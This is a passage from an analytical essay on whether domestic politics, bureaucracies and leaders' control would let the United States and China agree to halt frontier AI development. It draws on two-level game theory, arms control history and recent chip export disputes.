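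If constraints help, a president might want to create one, for example by submitting the halt as a treaty when she could have avoided a vote. In *Domestic Institutions and International Bargaining* (1995), Mo found that a negotiator will not grant such a veto if the other country is unsure what she wants and the veto holder's preferences differ too much from her own. In the earlier *The Logic of Two-Level Games with Endogenous Domestic Coalitions* (1994), Mo gave the negotiator interests of her own and found that a tougher domestic player with a veto could harm her.

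Humphreys, in *Strategic Ratification*, argues that two-level-game models make ratifiers too passive. In Putnam's version, a ratifier who prefers an 8-month halt to none will accept it, so she has no effect. But if a rejection only sends the leaders back to negotiate, she might reject 8 months in the hope of getting 6. Humphreys adds such a ratifier to a model in which two negotiators take turns making offers, and finds that she usually helps the negotiator whose offers she prefers, even when she would rather have any deal than none.

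He also gives an example where a ratifier hurts both sides. Two negotiators bargain over two issues, and without a ratifier one of them proposes his ideal outcome, which is worth 10 to him and 9 to the other. A patient ratifier would block this and wait for something better. To satisfy her, the proposer has to give way to her on the issue the other negotiator cares about most, and the payoffs fall to 9.7 for him and 8.3 for the other negotiator.

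Humphreys finds that a negotiator gains from having hawks behind her on the issue that divides the two countries, but loses when her own side is divided on an issue where the negotiators agree. If both leaders want strict security at data centres and some senators want it looser, China could win over those senators by agreeing to looser rules, without giving the president anything she wanted. Humphreys assumes that everyone is worse off if the talks fail. That isn't true of a senator who is content for the race to continue, so Putnam's simpler version is probably a better guide to her behaviour.

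### Promises that leaders cannot keep

Smaller win-sets raise the risk of involuntary defection. Putnam found that the leaders at Bonn worried less about cheating than about whether Carter could get his energy promises past his opponents at home. Carter sent a senior senator, Robert Byrd, to Bonn before the summit, and then discussed his political problems with Schmidt in private. He needed to persuade Schmidt that the United States could not free oil prices immediately but could do so by 1981.

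In Abraham and colleagues' model, a threat to resume racing can deter cheating. It does not solve this problem, because it gives a leader a reason to comply but not the votes or authority to do so. If a Chinese company hides a training run from its own government, carrying out the threat punishes officials who were trying to keep the agreement and probably strengthens those who opposed it.

Countries may also have to ratify the halt more than once. Suppose it lasts 6 months and needs renewing twice, and that each country has an 80 percent chance of approving it each time. If the decisions are independent, the chance of getting all six approvals is about 26 percent. They would not be independent, since a halt that had worked for 6 months would be easier to renew. But a forecaster who considers only whether the halt is signed will be too optimistic.

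This reasoning can be applied to published plans for AI agreements. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts an agreement in which the United States and China lead a coalition and sit on an executive council. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) studies the conditions for relaxing or ending such a deal. It suggests treating the most important countries as rational actors and quantifying their beliefs about risks, benefits and who is likely to reach a given level of AI first. A two-level version would also need to quantify the beliefs of each country's ratifiers. The paper also suggests that governments willing to negotiate would probably take the danger seriously, because leading AI figures in the United States and China signed a statement about it in 2023, but most of those signatories would have no part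 in ratifying an agreement.

### Who ratifies in China?

China's legislature formally approves important treaties through its Standing Committee, but in practice it accepts what the party leadership has decided. A two-level game is still possible, since Putnam said that ratification need not be democratic. His example was Japan in 1930, where the constitution gave the armed forces a special role in approving a naval treaty. *Why Democracies Cooperate More* also points out that leaders in any political system have to meet some demands from interest groups.

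The political scientist Susan Shirk described one way this could work in *The Political Logic of Economic Reform in China* (1993). The party's top leaders appoint senior officials, but many of those officials sit on the Central Committee, which formally elects the leaders. Shirk argued that each group therefore had some power over the other, and that leaders competing for power had to offer policies that ministry and provincial officials liked. She was writing about the 1980s, when no leader had as much control over appointments as Xi has today.

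China's entry into the World Trade Organization is an example of informal ratification. In April 1999 Premier Zhu Rongji went to Washington with large trade concessions. President Bill Clinton turned the deal down, and American officials published a list of what Zhu had offered. Ministries and industries that stood to lose from foreign competition then attacked him at home. Their opposition made an agreement harder to reach, but they did not have a veto, and the two governments signed a broadly similar deal that November with the support of China's top leader, Jiang Zemin.

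An informal veto of the halt agreement would more likely come from a body whose cooperation the deal needed. The security body in the example could block the deal without openly opposing Xi, either by telling him that inspectors were certain to steal secrets or by delaying their visas until the Americans lost patience. Outsiders would not know whether it was acting on its own or on his instructions.

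This makes it hard for a Chinese negotiator to benefit from Schelling's conjecture. Putnam noted that an entrenched dictatorship cannot easily claim that domestic pressure prevents it from accepting a bad deal. If the Americans assume that Xi can overrule anyone, they will treat the security body's 7-month minimum as a bluff and hold out for 6. If the minimum is real, the talks will fail, even though remote monitoring of the data centres would have saved them.

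Jessica Chen Weiss's *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China* (2013) argues that Chinese leaders can make such claims believable by allowing nationalist protests, which are dangerous for the government because they can turn against it and are politically damaging to stop. Leaders who allow protests show that concessions would hurt them politically at home, while those who prevent protests show that they are willing to compromise. In May 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the government allowed large protests outside American diplomatic buildings. In April 2001, after an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter, the government kept protesters off the streets, and the two countries settled the dispute within days.

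Weiss argues that a protest can get out of hand whoever started it, so the risk is real even when the government arranges the protest rather than just allowing it. In 1999, the government provided buses for some of the students. Her mechanism seems less useful for the halt agreement, because few people would protest over a limit on the size of training runs as they did over a bombed embassy, and the security body's objections would be secret. Chinese leaders might have to show their constraints in another way, such as by letting American negotiators meet the officials who objected.

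Analysts should also be careful not to infer too much from the type of government. Dai (2002), in *Political Regimes and International Trade*, challenged an earlier finding that two democracies would agree on lower trade barriers than a democracy and an autocracy. She found that it depends on what the decision-makers want. If the main Chinese ratifiers feared losing control of advanced AI more than American senators did, the American side could be harder to satisfy.

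### Leaders' own wishes, and deals that are not treaties

In the simplest version of the model, a leader has no views of her own and only looks for a deal that will pass at home. Putnam dropped this assumption later in the article, because a leader can refuse a deal that her ratifiers would accept. He cited Woodrow Wilson, who helped negotiate the Treaty of Versailles after the First World War. Perhaps 80 percent of American senators and the public supported the treaty with certain reservations, and Britain and France would have accepted them. Wilson refused the reservations, and the Senate rejected the treaty.

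A leader may also want a deal but fear losing the people who keep her in power. An American president whose strongest supporters want to beat China might be able to get the 67 Senate votes needed to ratify a treaty halting AI development, mostly from the other party, but decide that the treaty is not worth the damage to her own party.

Ratifiers are harder to identify when a deal is not a treaty. A president could sign the halt as a political commitment without a Senate vote, as Barack Obama did with the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. The senators who accepted a halt of at most 6 months would then lose their formal veto. But Congress could still refuse to pay for inspectors, AI companies could challenge the halt in court, and the next president could abandon it. *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) treats voters as the domestic constraint. It finds that if voters choose leaders based on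 how they expect those leaders to act in the future, hawkish leaders may reject deals that would benefit both countries.

An analyst can identify the ratifiers before a deal's outcome is known by listing the obligations in the draft and who would have to act on each one. She will still have to guess what they would accept, and governments themselves are bad at this. Putnam reported that the Bonn negotiators were usually wrong about politics in each other's countries.

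Leaders also have reasons to mislead each other about who is setting the limit. A president who privately wants a halt of no more than 6 months can claim that she would accept 12 but the Senate is holding her back. Chinese negotiators would hear the same claim and face the same limit whether or not it was true. They could test the claim by offering something the reluctant senators had asked for and the president did not need. If the senators accepted it and she still refused to go beyond 6 months, she was probably the one setting the limit.

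## Can the top leader override everyone else?

A president who tells Chinese negotiators that the Senate is holding her back on a treaty may be telling the truth. That excuse is harder to use for a cyberattack, because she can order one without asking senators. Many AI scenarios depend on decisions that a leader can make without the legislature. If leaders can impose their own choice whenever the stakes are high enough, a forecaster can use the single-actor model for the most important decisions and the other three models for ordinary policy. But leaders may be unable to impose their choices, or may do so by methods that leave them badly informed. The single-actor model would then fail for the decisions where scenario writers most rely on it.

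### The president picks the players

Krasner (1972) made the classic case that presidents can override their officials in *Are Bureaucracies Important?* Allison's Model III treats officials as players who bring their own preferences to the bargaining. Krasner objected that the president chooses most of the players and sets the rules. Cabinet members owe him their jobs and share more of his views than randomly chosen candidates would. If they disagree with him too much, he dismisses them. He also decides whom to listen to, which is why Kennedy's brother mattered so much in the Cuban missile crisis. A president can also move a task to another agency or support a cut in an agency's budget, so officials who want to protect their agency have a reason to please him.

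Krasner accepted that agencies sometimes make policy by themselves, but thought they could do so only when the president was not paying attention. On this view, a forecaster should expect plenty of bureaucratic politics over chip exports in a quiet year, but much less when a rival seems close to superintelligence.

Krasner also re-examined Allison's evidence from the Cuban missile crisis. At the start, Kennedy ruled out doing nothing or relying on diplomacy alone. Krasner considered this the most important decision of the crisis, and one that only the president had the authority to make. Allison had listed so many political dangers in a mild response that Kennedy seemed to have no choice, but Krasner replied that a different president might have accepted them. On 27 October, after a U-2 was lost over Cuba, Kennedy overruled his advisers' decision to bomb an anti-aircraft site.

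Some of the delays that Allison blamed on organisations also had other causes. Krasner attributes only five of the last ten days of delay before the successful U-2 flight to the quarrel between the CIA and the Air Force, and the rest to an engine failure and bad weather.

Krasner was less confident about what happened after Kennedy decided. Kennedy gave the blockade nearly all his time, yet the Navy was forcing Soviet submarines to the surface before he and his advisers knew it had made contact with them. Krasner conceded that Allison was more convincing about how governments carry out policy than about how they choose it. He also accepted that a president who is short of time may have to choose from whatever options the agencies have ready. This weakens the case for expecting the single-actor model to work best in a crisis, because the leader has less time to use the extra authority that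 a crisis brings.

Monten and Bennett (2010), in *Models of Crisis Decision Making and the 1990–91 Gulf War*, found a similar division. Presidents were most powerful in setting the agenda, choosing among options and handling crises. Bureaucratic politics better explained how officials drew up the options. Officials therefore still have some influence over a president who decides alone, because they can leave an option off her list.

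### A test on the US Navy

In *Do Bureaucratic Politics Matter?* (1994), the American political scientist Edward Rhodes tested Model III on weapons purchases, where Allison had expected it to work well. Observers often described the US Navy as divided into rival "unions" of aviators, submariners and surface sailors. Rhodes asked whether what the Navy bought depended on which union its top officer, the chief of naval operations, came from.

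He looked at aircraft's share of the Navy's procurement budget from 1956 to 1988, the types of ship the Navy built from 1953 to 1988, and yearly changes in the make-up of the fleet from 1950 to 1986. For the budget, he estimated an equation of this form:

aircraft share = a + b(aviator) + c(submariner) + d(war) + e(year)

"Aviator" equals 1 when the chief is an aviator and 0 otherwise, and "submariner" and "war" work the same way. So b measures how much larger aircraft's share is under an aviator than under a surface sailor, after controlling for war and the long-term trend. Model III predicts that b is positive, but Rhodes found no statistically significant effect. The only significant result was a gradual fall in aircraft's share.

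Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, a surface officer who led the Navy from 1970 to 1974, claimed to have corrected his predecessors' favouritism towards aviation. Aircraft received 34.5 percent of the procurement budget under him, compared with an average of 35.5 percent under the previous three chiefs and 31.6 percent under his immediate predecessor. None of these differences was statistically significant. The results for shipbuilding and the fleet did not support Model III either. Rhodes concluded that people's ideas about naval warfare explained the fleet better than their interests did.

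This is strong evidence against a crude version of Model III, in which whoever holds the top job buys what his own group wants, but it does not show that presidents were in charge. Rhodes searched documents in Lyndon Johnson's presidential library and found no evidence that Johnson ever considered the overall shape of the Navy, although many of its ships were about to become obsolete at the same time.

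A small effect would also be hard to detect with this test, because only about a dozen men led the Navy in these years. Bargaining could hide the effect Rhodes was looking for, too. If every chief needs support from the other unions, his background may be a poor guide to what the Navy will buy. Louis Denfeld, a destroyer officer, reportedly became chief in 1947 after striking a deal with naval aviators.

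### How control can make a leader worse informed

Krasner thought an attentive president could make the bureaucracy give him alternatives. Tyler Jost, a political scientist at Brown University, argues in *Bureaucracies at War* (2024) that whether leaders get those alternatives depends on how they have arranged the flow of information. Jost agrees that leaders make the final decisions about war and peace, but he asks what information they have when they decide.

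He classifies governments by whether diplomats, defence officials and intelligence officers have regular access to the leader, and whether they can see and challenge each other's information. In an "integrated" system, both are true. In a "siloed" system, each agency reports to the leader separately, so nobody else catches its mistakes. In a "fragmented" system, the leader shuts the agencies out, and officials stop looking for information that the leader will not use.

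*Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, Mastro's (2025) review of the book, describes how Jost recorded the national security institutions of 152 countries from 1946 to 2015 and compared them with the results of international crises. Leaders with integrated systems achieved their goals more often than other leaders. In Mastro's reading, the type of system predicted decisions in a crisis better than whether the country was a democracy.

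Some leaders choose a worse system because well-informed officials can leak, criticise the leader in public or, in some countries, stage a coup. In ChinaTalk's interview *CCP Wartime Decisionmaking*, Jost describes how Lyndon Johnson moved decisions about Vietnam out of the National Security Council and into a small Tuesday lunch because he believed that news of council meetings would "leak out like a sieve". Several officials who doubted that escalation would work lost their chance to persuade him. Johnson firmly controlled the decision to escalate, and Jost thinks the way he kept control contributed to the mistake.

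Jost's Chinese cases include two crises under Mao Zedong. In 1962 Chiang Kai-shek, who ruled Taiwan, was preparing to attack mainland China after Mao's economic policies had caused a famine there. Mao consulted the Politburo, the military and the Foreign Ministry. The diplomats suspected that Chiang was acting without American support, and they used a channel to the American ambassador in Warsaw to find out. The reply, which Kennedy had approved, confirmed this. China publicly mobilised troops but did not attack.

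By 1969 Mao had purged much of the foreign policy bureaucracy in the Cultural Revolution. He feared a Soviet attack and thought that hitting first would make Moscow back down, so Chinese troops ambushed Soviet forces on the border in March. The Soviet Union instead escalated, opening a second front in August and making veiled nuclear threats that autumn. Jost says Soviet records show no plan to attack before the ambush. Jost's *The Institutional Origins of Miscalculation in China's International Crises* compares these two crises with the spy plane collision of 2001.

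Deng Xiaoping's invasion of Vietnam in 1979 shows how bad news can reach a leader too late. Deng wanted to teach Vietnam a lesson with a quick display of strength. Officials were afraid to speak openly in formal meetings, so most of the reliable information about the army's weakness reached him informally, around January, after he had committed himself to the war. Chinese troops eventually reached their objectives, but they advanced slowly, suffered heavy casualties and did not impress the Vietnamese.

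Fear can make a leader's advisers less reliable. Suppose a Chinese leader is considering whether to sabotage an American data centre. Half of such plans would work, and his cyber unit judges them correctly 80 percent of the time. If the unit is honest, a favourable report means an 80 percent chance of success. But suppose the unit is afraid to disappoint him and turns half of its unfavourable judgements into favourable ones. Out of 100 plans, it would endorse 45 of the 50 that would work and 30 of the 50 that would fail, so a favourable report would mean only a 60 percent chance of success.

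If the leader does not know about the distortion, he will attack too readily. If he knows about it and wants at least a 70 percent chance of success, he will never attack on the unit's advice, even when the plan is sound. Jost expects attacking too readily to be the more common mistake, because people enjoy good news and do not discount it enough. A second agency with access to the same evidence would make it harder for the unit to change its findings.

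Jost's evidence does not prove that better institutions cause better decisions. An insecure leader might both exclude his officials and take more risks abroad, which would produce the same pattern. Mastro adds that officials often lack good information themselves, and that leaders can misread accurate reports by fitting them to their existing beliefs. It is also unclear which kind of system can combine information fastest, which could matter a great deal if a government had only days to respond to a rival's breakthrough.

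### Trump, Nvidia and the Chinese market

Trump's decisions on AI chips are a good test of Krasner's argument, because the president paid close attention and changed American policy more than once. Nvidia had designed its H20 chip to comply with American limits on exports to China. In April 2025 the administration began requiring a licence for it, which stopped sales. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied against the restriction and met Trump. In July the company announced that the government would grant licences, and in August Trump confirmed that Nvidia would give the government 15 percent of its revenue from those sales. Members of Congress objected but did not stop the deal.

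Chinese officials then discouraged the sales that Trump had allowed. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security weaknesses in the H20, which Nvidia denied. Companies came under pressure to buy Chinese chips instead. Nvidia sold about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, out of total revenue of about $57 billion.

In December 2025 Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers, and that the government would take 25 percent. The Commerce Department took about five weeks to turn his post into a rule. The rule required exporters to get a licence for each sale and have the chips tested by an independent laboratory in the United States, and it capped sales to China at half of Nvidia's American sales of the product. The Constitution forbids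 taxes on exports, so the administration arranged to collect its share as a tariff when the chips entered the United States on their way to China.

Members of Congress tried to limit the sales. In autumn 2025 the Senate passed a defence bill with a provision giving American customers priority for advanced chips, but negotiators left it out of the final law. In January 2026 a House committee approved a bill that would let Congress block sales of chips like the H200, but a committee vote could not change the policy by itself.

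By the spring of 2026 the new policy had produced few results. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin, a technology executive who wants narrower export controls, reports that the Chinese government was requiring companies to get approval before buying H200s. Recent remarks by Commerce Secretary Lutnick suggested that Nvidia had not yet sold any to China. Graylin cites this as evidence that Beijing was slowing down its own AI companies.

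| Who was involved | What they did | Could they stop legal sales? |
|---|---|---|
| Trump | Restricted the H20, then allowed it and later the H200 | Yes |
| Commerce Department | Wrote the rules and handled licences | It could delay sales, but Trump could overrule it |
| Congress | Considered limits | Only by passing a law, probably over Trump's veto |
| Nvidia | Lobbied for access to China | Yes, by selling its chips elsewhere |
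| Chinese regulators | Raised security concerns and required approvals | Yes |
| Chinese AI companies | Weighed better chips against official pressure | Yes, if none of them bought |

The number of chips that Nvidia can legally ship to China is the smallest of four numbers: how many the United States licenses, how many Nvidia supplies, how many Beijing approves and how many Chinese companies order. Suppose these are 100,000, 80,000, zero and 200,000. Nvidia then ships nothing, even if the United States doubles its figure. If Trump sets the American figure to zero, Nvidia also ships nothing, whatever the other three numbers are. He could therefore end legal sales by himself, but he needed Nvidia, Beijing and Chinese companies to cooperate to start them.

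This case supports Krasner's view of American politics. Trump got the policy he wanted despite opposition in Congress, and the main obstacle was a foreign government. A single-actor model of China can also explain the result fairly well. China had just lost access to a chip without warning, so it had good reason not to depend on the same supplier again, and it wanted to build up its own chip industry. But a forecaster would need to model more than one Chinese actor to predict how many companies would ask for exemptions and how many the regulators would grant.

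Trump's freedom to change his mind may also have made his offer less valuable. A Chinese company planning a data centre needs to know that it can buy chips and spare parts for several years. If a president can allow the sales in a single post, he can stop them just as easily. A policy that Congress and the agencies had accepted would have been harder to obtain, but Chinese buyers could have relied on it more.

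### Officials whom the president did not appoint

Krasner's argument depends on the president's power over people he appoints and can dismiss. It does not apply to state governors and legislators, some of whom have passed AI laws that the White House opposed.

In 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of Trump's budget bill. The Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. In September California's governor signed a law on frontier AI safety. In a December executive order, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them. Later that month New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027 and requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

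Trump could order federal lawyers to challenge these laws, but he needed Congress or the courts to override them. Hochul negotiated changes to the RAISE Act that brought it closer to California's law, so the act's opponents had some influence over its content.

These laws would not give a governor much control over a race to superintelligence. They mostly require companies to produce plans and reports, and a president who took over a leading AI project for national security reasons would not need New York's consent. But a company that lost control of an AI system might have to tell state officials within three days, even if the White House wanted to keep the incident secret. A scenario in which "the United States" hides such an accident from the public and from China would need a reason for those officials to keep quiet.

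### Xi's divided responsibilities

Overriding other officials should be easier in China, because Xi has much more power over provincial leaders than an American president has over governors. But according to Asia Society, he has divided responsibility for AI among several senior leaders since the 2022 party congress.

| Leader | Main responsibilities that affect AI |
|---|---|
| Cai Qi | Internet regulation, control of information and party security |
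| Ding Xuexiang | Economic planning, research, and state programmes for AI and chips |
| He Lifeng | Finance and trade talks with the United States |
| Zhang Guoqing | Industry, hardware standards and state companies |

The military, which reports to Xi separately, has its own groups in cities such as Shenzhen to look for useful commercial advances.

Krasner might see this arrangement as evidence of Xi's control, because it prevents any one colleague from dominating AI policy and gives Xi several sources of advice. Jost would ask whether those sources can check each other. In the ChinaTalk interview, he says he is fairly convinced that Xi inherited a system in which the military and the civilian agencies reported to the leader separately. Xi seems to have tightened his hold on the military without connecting it to the civilian agencies. The military can therefore send him an alarming report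 about an American AI project without any civilian expert having examined the report. Jost is cautious about this because, although junior officials say they are afraid to speak openly, outsiders do not know whether Xi's closest advisers feel the same.

Xi may also know less about Chinese companies than his power over them suggests. Graylin claims that neither government knew much about what DeepSeek had achieved before it became famous in January 2025. If so, an American analyst who assumed that "China" knew about every Chinese laboratory breakthrough would have been wrong about DeepSeek's, one of the most important.

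The division of responsibilities could also complicate a deal on chips. He Lifeng might promise American negotiators that Chinese companies will buy H200s. But Zhang has influence over the rules on foreign chips in state systems, and Cai helps oversee the regulator that questioned Nvidia. Xi could order all three to cooperate, and they would probably obey. He would first have to notice the problem, though, and he might hear three different accounts of it.

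A clear instruction from the top can still be slow to take effect. The National Data Administration, which China created in 2023, is supposed to build a national market for data and reduce the large technology companies' hold on it. Asia Society says companies have reportedly resisted early attempts even to list what data they have.

### Deciding once and deciding every day

Leaders have the most control over one-time decisions that a few people under their direct command can carry out. Kennedy could refuse to bomb the anti-aircraft site, and Trump could call off the signing of his AI order a few hours beforehand. A leader can also commit a country to a principle in a single meeting. In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society calls this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries so far.

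Talks that need officials to keep working together are harder to sustain. The United States and China held their first official AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, but it did not continue after the American administration changed. Asia Society blames a gap between expertise and authority, since generalist diplomats and White House staff ran the talks. The change of president is a simpler explanation, though the two explanations are hard to separate.

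The halt agreement would need this kind of continuing work, because a leader's order would not be enough by itself. One refusal can break a halt, just as one refusal can stop a legal chip sale. Suppose the two countries each order ten large data centres to stop training, and each centre has a 99 percent chance of complying in any given month. If these chances are independent, the probability that all 20 comply for six months is only about 30 percent. Good inspectors or heavy penalties could raise it.

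A strike on a data centre fits the single-actor model more closely, since Xi could order it in one evening and one unit might carry it out. The model is more likely to be wrong about how Xi decides than about how his order is carried out, because he would be relying on reports from people who might be afraid to tell him that the attack would fail.

A leader's attention is also limited. Kennedy gave the missile crisis nearly all his time, but it lasted less than two weeks. A president supervising a six-month halt would have a budget to pass and perhaps an election to fight. Officials who disliked the halt could wait until she was busy with something else.

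## Do internal divisions prevent a US–China agreement?

Scenario writers disagree about what it takes for the United States and China to sign a halt agreement. In a single-actor scenario, they reach a deal if both would gain from it and each can check that the other is complying. The bureaucratic and two-level-game models also require consent at home and agencies that can do what the leaders promised. Officials who dislike the agreement can resist it once the president who signed it is busy with other matters. Domestic politics can block a deal or change its terms, but it can also make the deal more believable, for instance when a known sceptic supports it.

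Each explanation predicts a different kind of failure. If mistrust is the obstacle, negotiators argue about inspections and what each side would give up. If domestic opposition is the obstacle, particular people demand concessions or withhold their votes. If institutions are missing, the leaders announce an agreement and nobody follows it up. Many negotiations show more than one of these failures.

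### What the test ban cost Kennedy

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They had also discussed banning underground tests, which are hard to distinguish from earthquakes, but could not agree on how many inspections to allow each year. The United States had lowered its demand to seven, and the Soviet Union offered three.

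Mistrust seems to be one reason for this, since the Americans feared cheating and the Soviets feared spying. Khrushchev gave another to Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor who carried messages between him and Kennedy. He said he had persuaded his ministers to accept three inspections because he believed the Americans would settle for that number, and that the Americans had made him look foolish by asking for more. Kennedy had to worry about whether the Senate would accept so few. Each leader had a motive to exaggerate his troubles at home, so it is hard to say how much those troubles mattered.

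The narrower treaty needed no inspections, because each country could detect the other's atmospheric tests from a distance. It still needed the votes of two thirds of the Senate, and many senators wanted to know what the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought. The Chiefs supported it on four conditions: an active programme of underground tests, well-funded weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric testing, and better monitoring of Soviet tests. Kennedy accepted all four, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, told senators that he would probably have opposed the treaty if Kennedy had not already signed it.

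The United States carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it, and the later tests were all underground. A single-actor analyst could reply that the country would have moved its tests underground anyway, and it probably would have done much of this testing without the Chiefs' conditions. But the conditions publicly committed Kennedy to a large programme, which made it harder for him or his successors to cut back.

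Similar bargaining could weaken an agreement to halt large training runs. The Pentagon might support the halt if the president promised more money for military AI and for data centres that could restart training quickly. The agreement would then pass, but it would slow AI development less than its text suggested.

### Why hawks get treaties more cheaply

Jimmy Carter had a harder time with SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear missiles and bombers, which he signed with the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev in June 1979. Sceptical senators wanted more defence spending in return for their votes. Carter approved a new missile, the MX, shortly before the signing, and in December he promised to raise defence spending by close to 5 percent a year after inflation. Later that month the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. In January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to postpone consideration of the treaty,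 which never came to a vote.

In *The Ratification Premium*, Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018) examine why it seems to "take a Nixon to go to China", meaning that a president known as a hawk can make peace with an adversary more easily. They conclude that doves can also get treaties approved, but have to make more concessions to do so. They argue that Carter had come close to securing approval of SALT II this way before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and other crises made the necessary concessions too great.

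The reason lies in what a president's signature tells senators, who know less than she does about whether the other country will comply. In the model, let m be the share of its resources that a country spends on its military, and n the share that its rival spends. Each politician values the outcome at

(1 − m) + g × m/(m + n)

The first part is what the country has left for other purposes. The second is its share of whatever the two countries are competing over. Hawks have a higher g because they care more about that competition.

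Suppose the country spends 24 percent and its rival 16 percent, and a treaty would cut these figures to 21 and 9 percent. If the rival cheats, it keeps spending 16 percent. The formula gives the following values for these invented numbers.

| President | No treaty | Treaty, and the rival complies | Treaty, and the rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk (g = 1) | 1.360 | 1.490 | 1.358 |
| Dove (g = 0.64) | 1.144 | 1.238 | 1.153 |

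The hawk gains from the treaty only if the rival complies, so senators who see her sign it can infer that she expects compliance. Because the dove wanted to spend less on the military anyway, she would gain even if the rival cheated, so senators can infer much less from her signature.

A dovish president can solve this problem by winning over a senator who specialises in defence and has seen the same intelligence. Such senators tend to be more hawkish than their colleagues, so they usually want something in return, such as a new weapon that the treaty does not cover. Their support is informative even when everyone knows that the president made a concession to get it. A defence specialist who thought the rival would cheat would have demanded much more, so the other senators can learn something from how little this one accepted.

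Kreps and colleagues list 15 arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia since 1945. Republican presidents signed nine, and all nine won approval with no more than six senators voting against. Democratic presidents signed six, of which four won approval. The two failures were SALT II and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which the Senate rejected 51 to 48 in 1999. The difference in success rates is not statistically significant. If the two failures had been distributed at random among the 15 treaties, both would have been under Democratic presidents about one time in seven.

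The study therefore relies more on two comparisons, each between a Republican's treaty and a Democrat's. Richard Nixon's first SALT agreements passed easily, while Carter offered large concessions for SALT II. The Moscow Treaty that George W. Bush signed in 2002 also passed easily, while Barack Obama offered large concessions for New START in 2010. Obama's government planned to spend about $85 billion over ten years on nuclear weapons laboratories and factories. New START passed by 71 votes to 26, although Senator Jon Kyl, who had bargained hardest for the money, voted against it.

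Two pairs of treaties are too few to rule out other explanations. Relations with Moscow were improving when Nixon negotiated and getting worse when Carter did. Bush's treaty was also only a few pages long and contained no new inspections, so hawks had less to object to. How much a president has to bargain could therefore depend on what the treaty requires as well as who signs it.

SALT II also suggests that ratification alone does not determine whether an agreement lasts. The United States and the Soviet Union broadly kept to its limits until 1986, although the Senate had never approved it. Each apparently preferred the limits to an open race, as a single-actor model would predict. The Senate approved the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences by 88 votes to 2, but George W. Bush withdrew from it 30 years later.

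### Cheating or losing control?

In 1972 the Soviet Union joined the United States and Britain in opening for signature a convention that banned biological weapons. It then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In the early 1970s the Soviet leadership set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people in laboratories and factories across the country. When anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, the government blamed contaminated meat.

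The programme began as deliberate cheating. The country's leaders approved and funded it for many years, so a disobedient laboratory is not a plausible explanation. A single-actor model explains it well, because the convention had no inspectors, the weapons might have been useful, and some Soviet officials assumed that the Americans were cheating too.

The leaders' control of the programme became less clear towards the end. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that in 1990 he drafted a decree for Mikhail Gorbachev to end the weapons work, and that his superior added a paragraph telling the factories to stay ready for production. In *The Dead Hand* (2009), the journalist David Hoffman reports that Boris Yeltsin told British diplomats in early 1992 that the people running the programme were fanatics who would not stop voluntarily. Yeltsin banned the work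 that spring, but the military never opened its main biological laboratories to foreign inspectors. Gorbachev knew more than he admitted to Western leaders, so his part was probably a mixture of deceit and weak control.

The American side had a small case of involuntary defection. Nixon ordered the destruction of the country's toxin weapons in 1970, but a CIA scientist kept about 11 grams of shellfish poison in a laboratory. The agency's leaders found out in 1975. An outsider who discovered the poison first might have concluded that the United States as a whole was secretly keeping its weapons.

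Diplomats' statements would not have helped an outsider tell these cases apart. Many Soviet diplomats knew nothing about Biopreparat, so their denials could be sincere and still false. Spending is better evidence, because a government can overlook 11 grams of poison but probably not the wages of tens of thousands of people.

A government's response when confronted is also evidence of whether it cheated or lost control. Suppose American intelligence finds a hidden Chinese training run during the halt, and an analyst thinks the two explanations are equally likely. She estimates that a government that had lost control would let inspectors into the data centre within a week 80 percent of the time, and one that was cheating would do so 20 percent of the time. The chance that China had lost control then rises to 80 percent if it lets them in within a week and falls to 20 percent if it refuses.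 A denial leaves the chance at 50 percent if both kinds of government would issue one.

Her figures would be wrong if a security agency could turn the inspectors away without asking Xi, a routine obstacle that the organisational model predicts. The test works best some time after the top leader has given a clear public order.

### From Geneva to Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Staff from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation. The Chinese delegation included officials from several ministries and was led by a Foreign Ministry official responsible for relations with North America. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on Chinese technology companies. They issued no joint statement.

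The change of president in January 2025 explains why the talks did not resume under Trump, but not why there was no second round in the eight months before that. In August 2024 the governments said they would hold one at a suitable time, but they had not done so by the time Biden left office.

Mistrust may explain why there was no second round, because the two delegations had come to talk about different things. Weak institutions may also explain it, given the gap between expertise and authority that Asia Society describes. These explanations are hard to separate, since officials who knew more about testing AI might have found a narrow technical subject that did not depend on trust. There is little sign that domestic opposition stopped a second round. Neither government needed a legislature's permission to meet, although the approaching American election gave the Chinese a reason to wait.

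Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that November that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, though conditions were not much better. China had suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control in July because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. But neither leader had to give up anything he was known to want, and neither asked to inspect the other's command systems. Congress endorsed a similar principle for American forces in a defence law the next month. Single-actor, bureaucratic and two-level-game models all explain the agreement easily, because it contained almost nothing for anyone at home to block.

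### Two summits and a dialogue with two names

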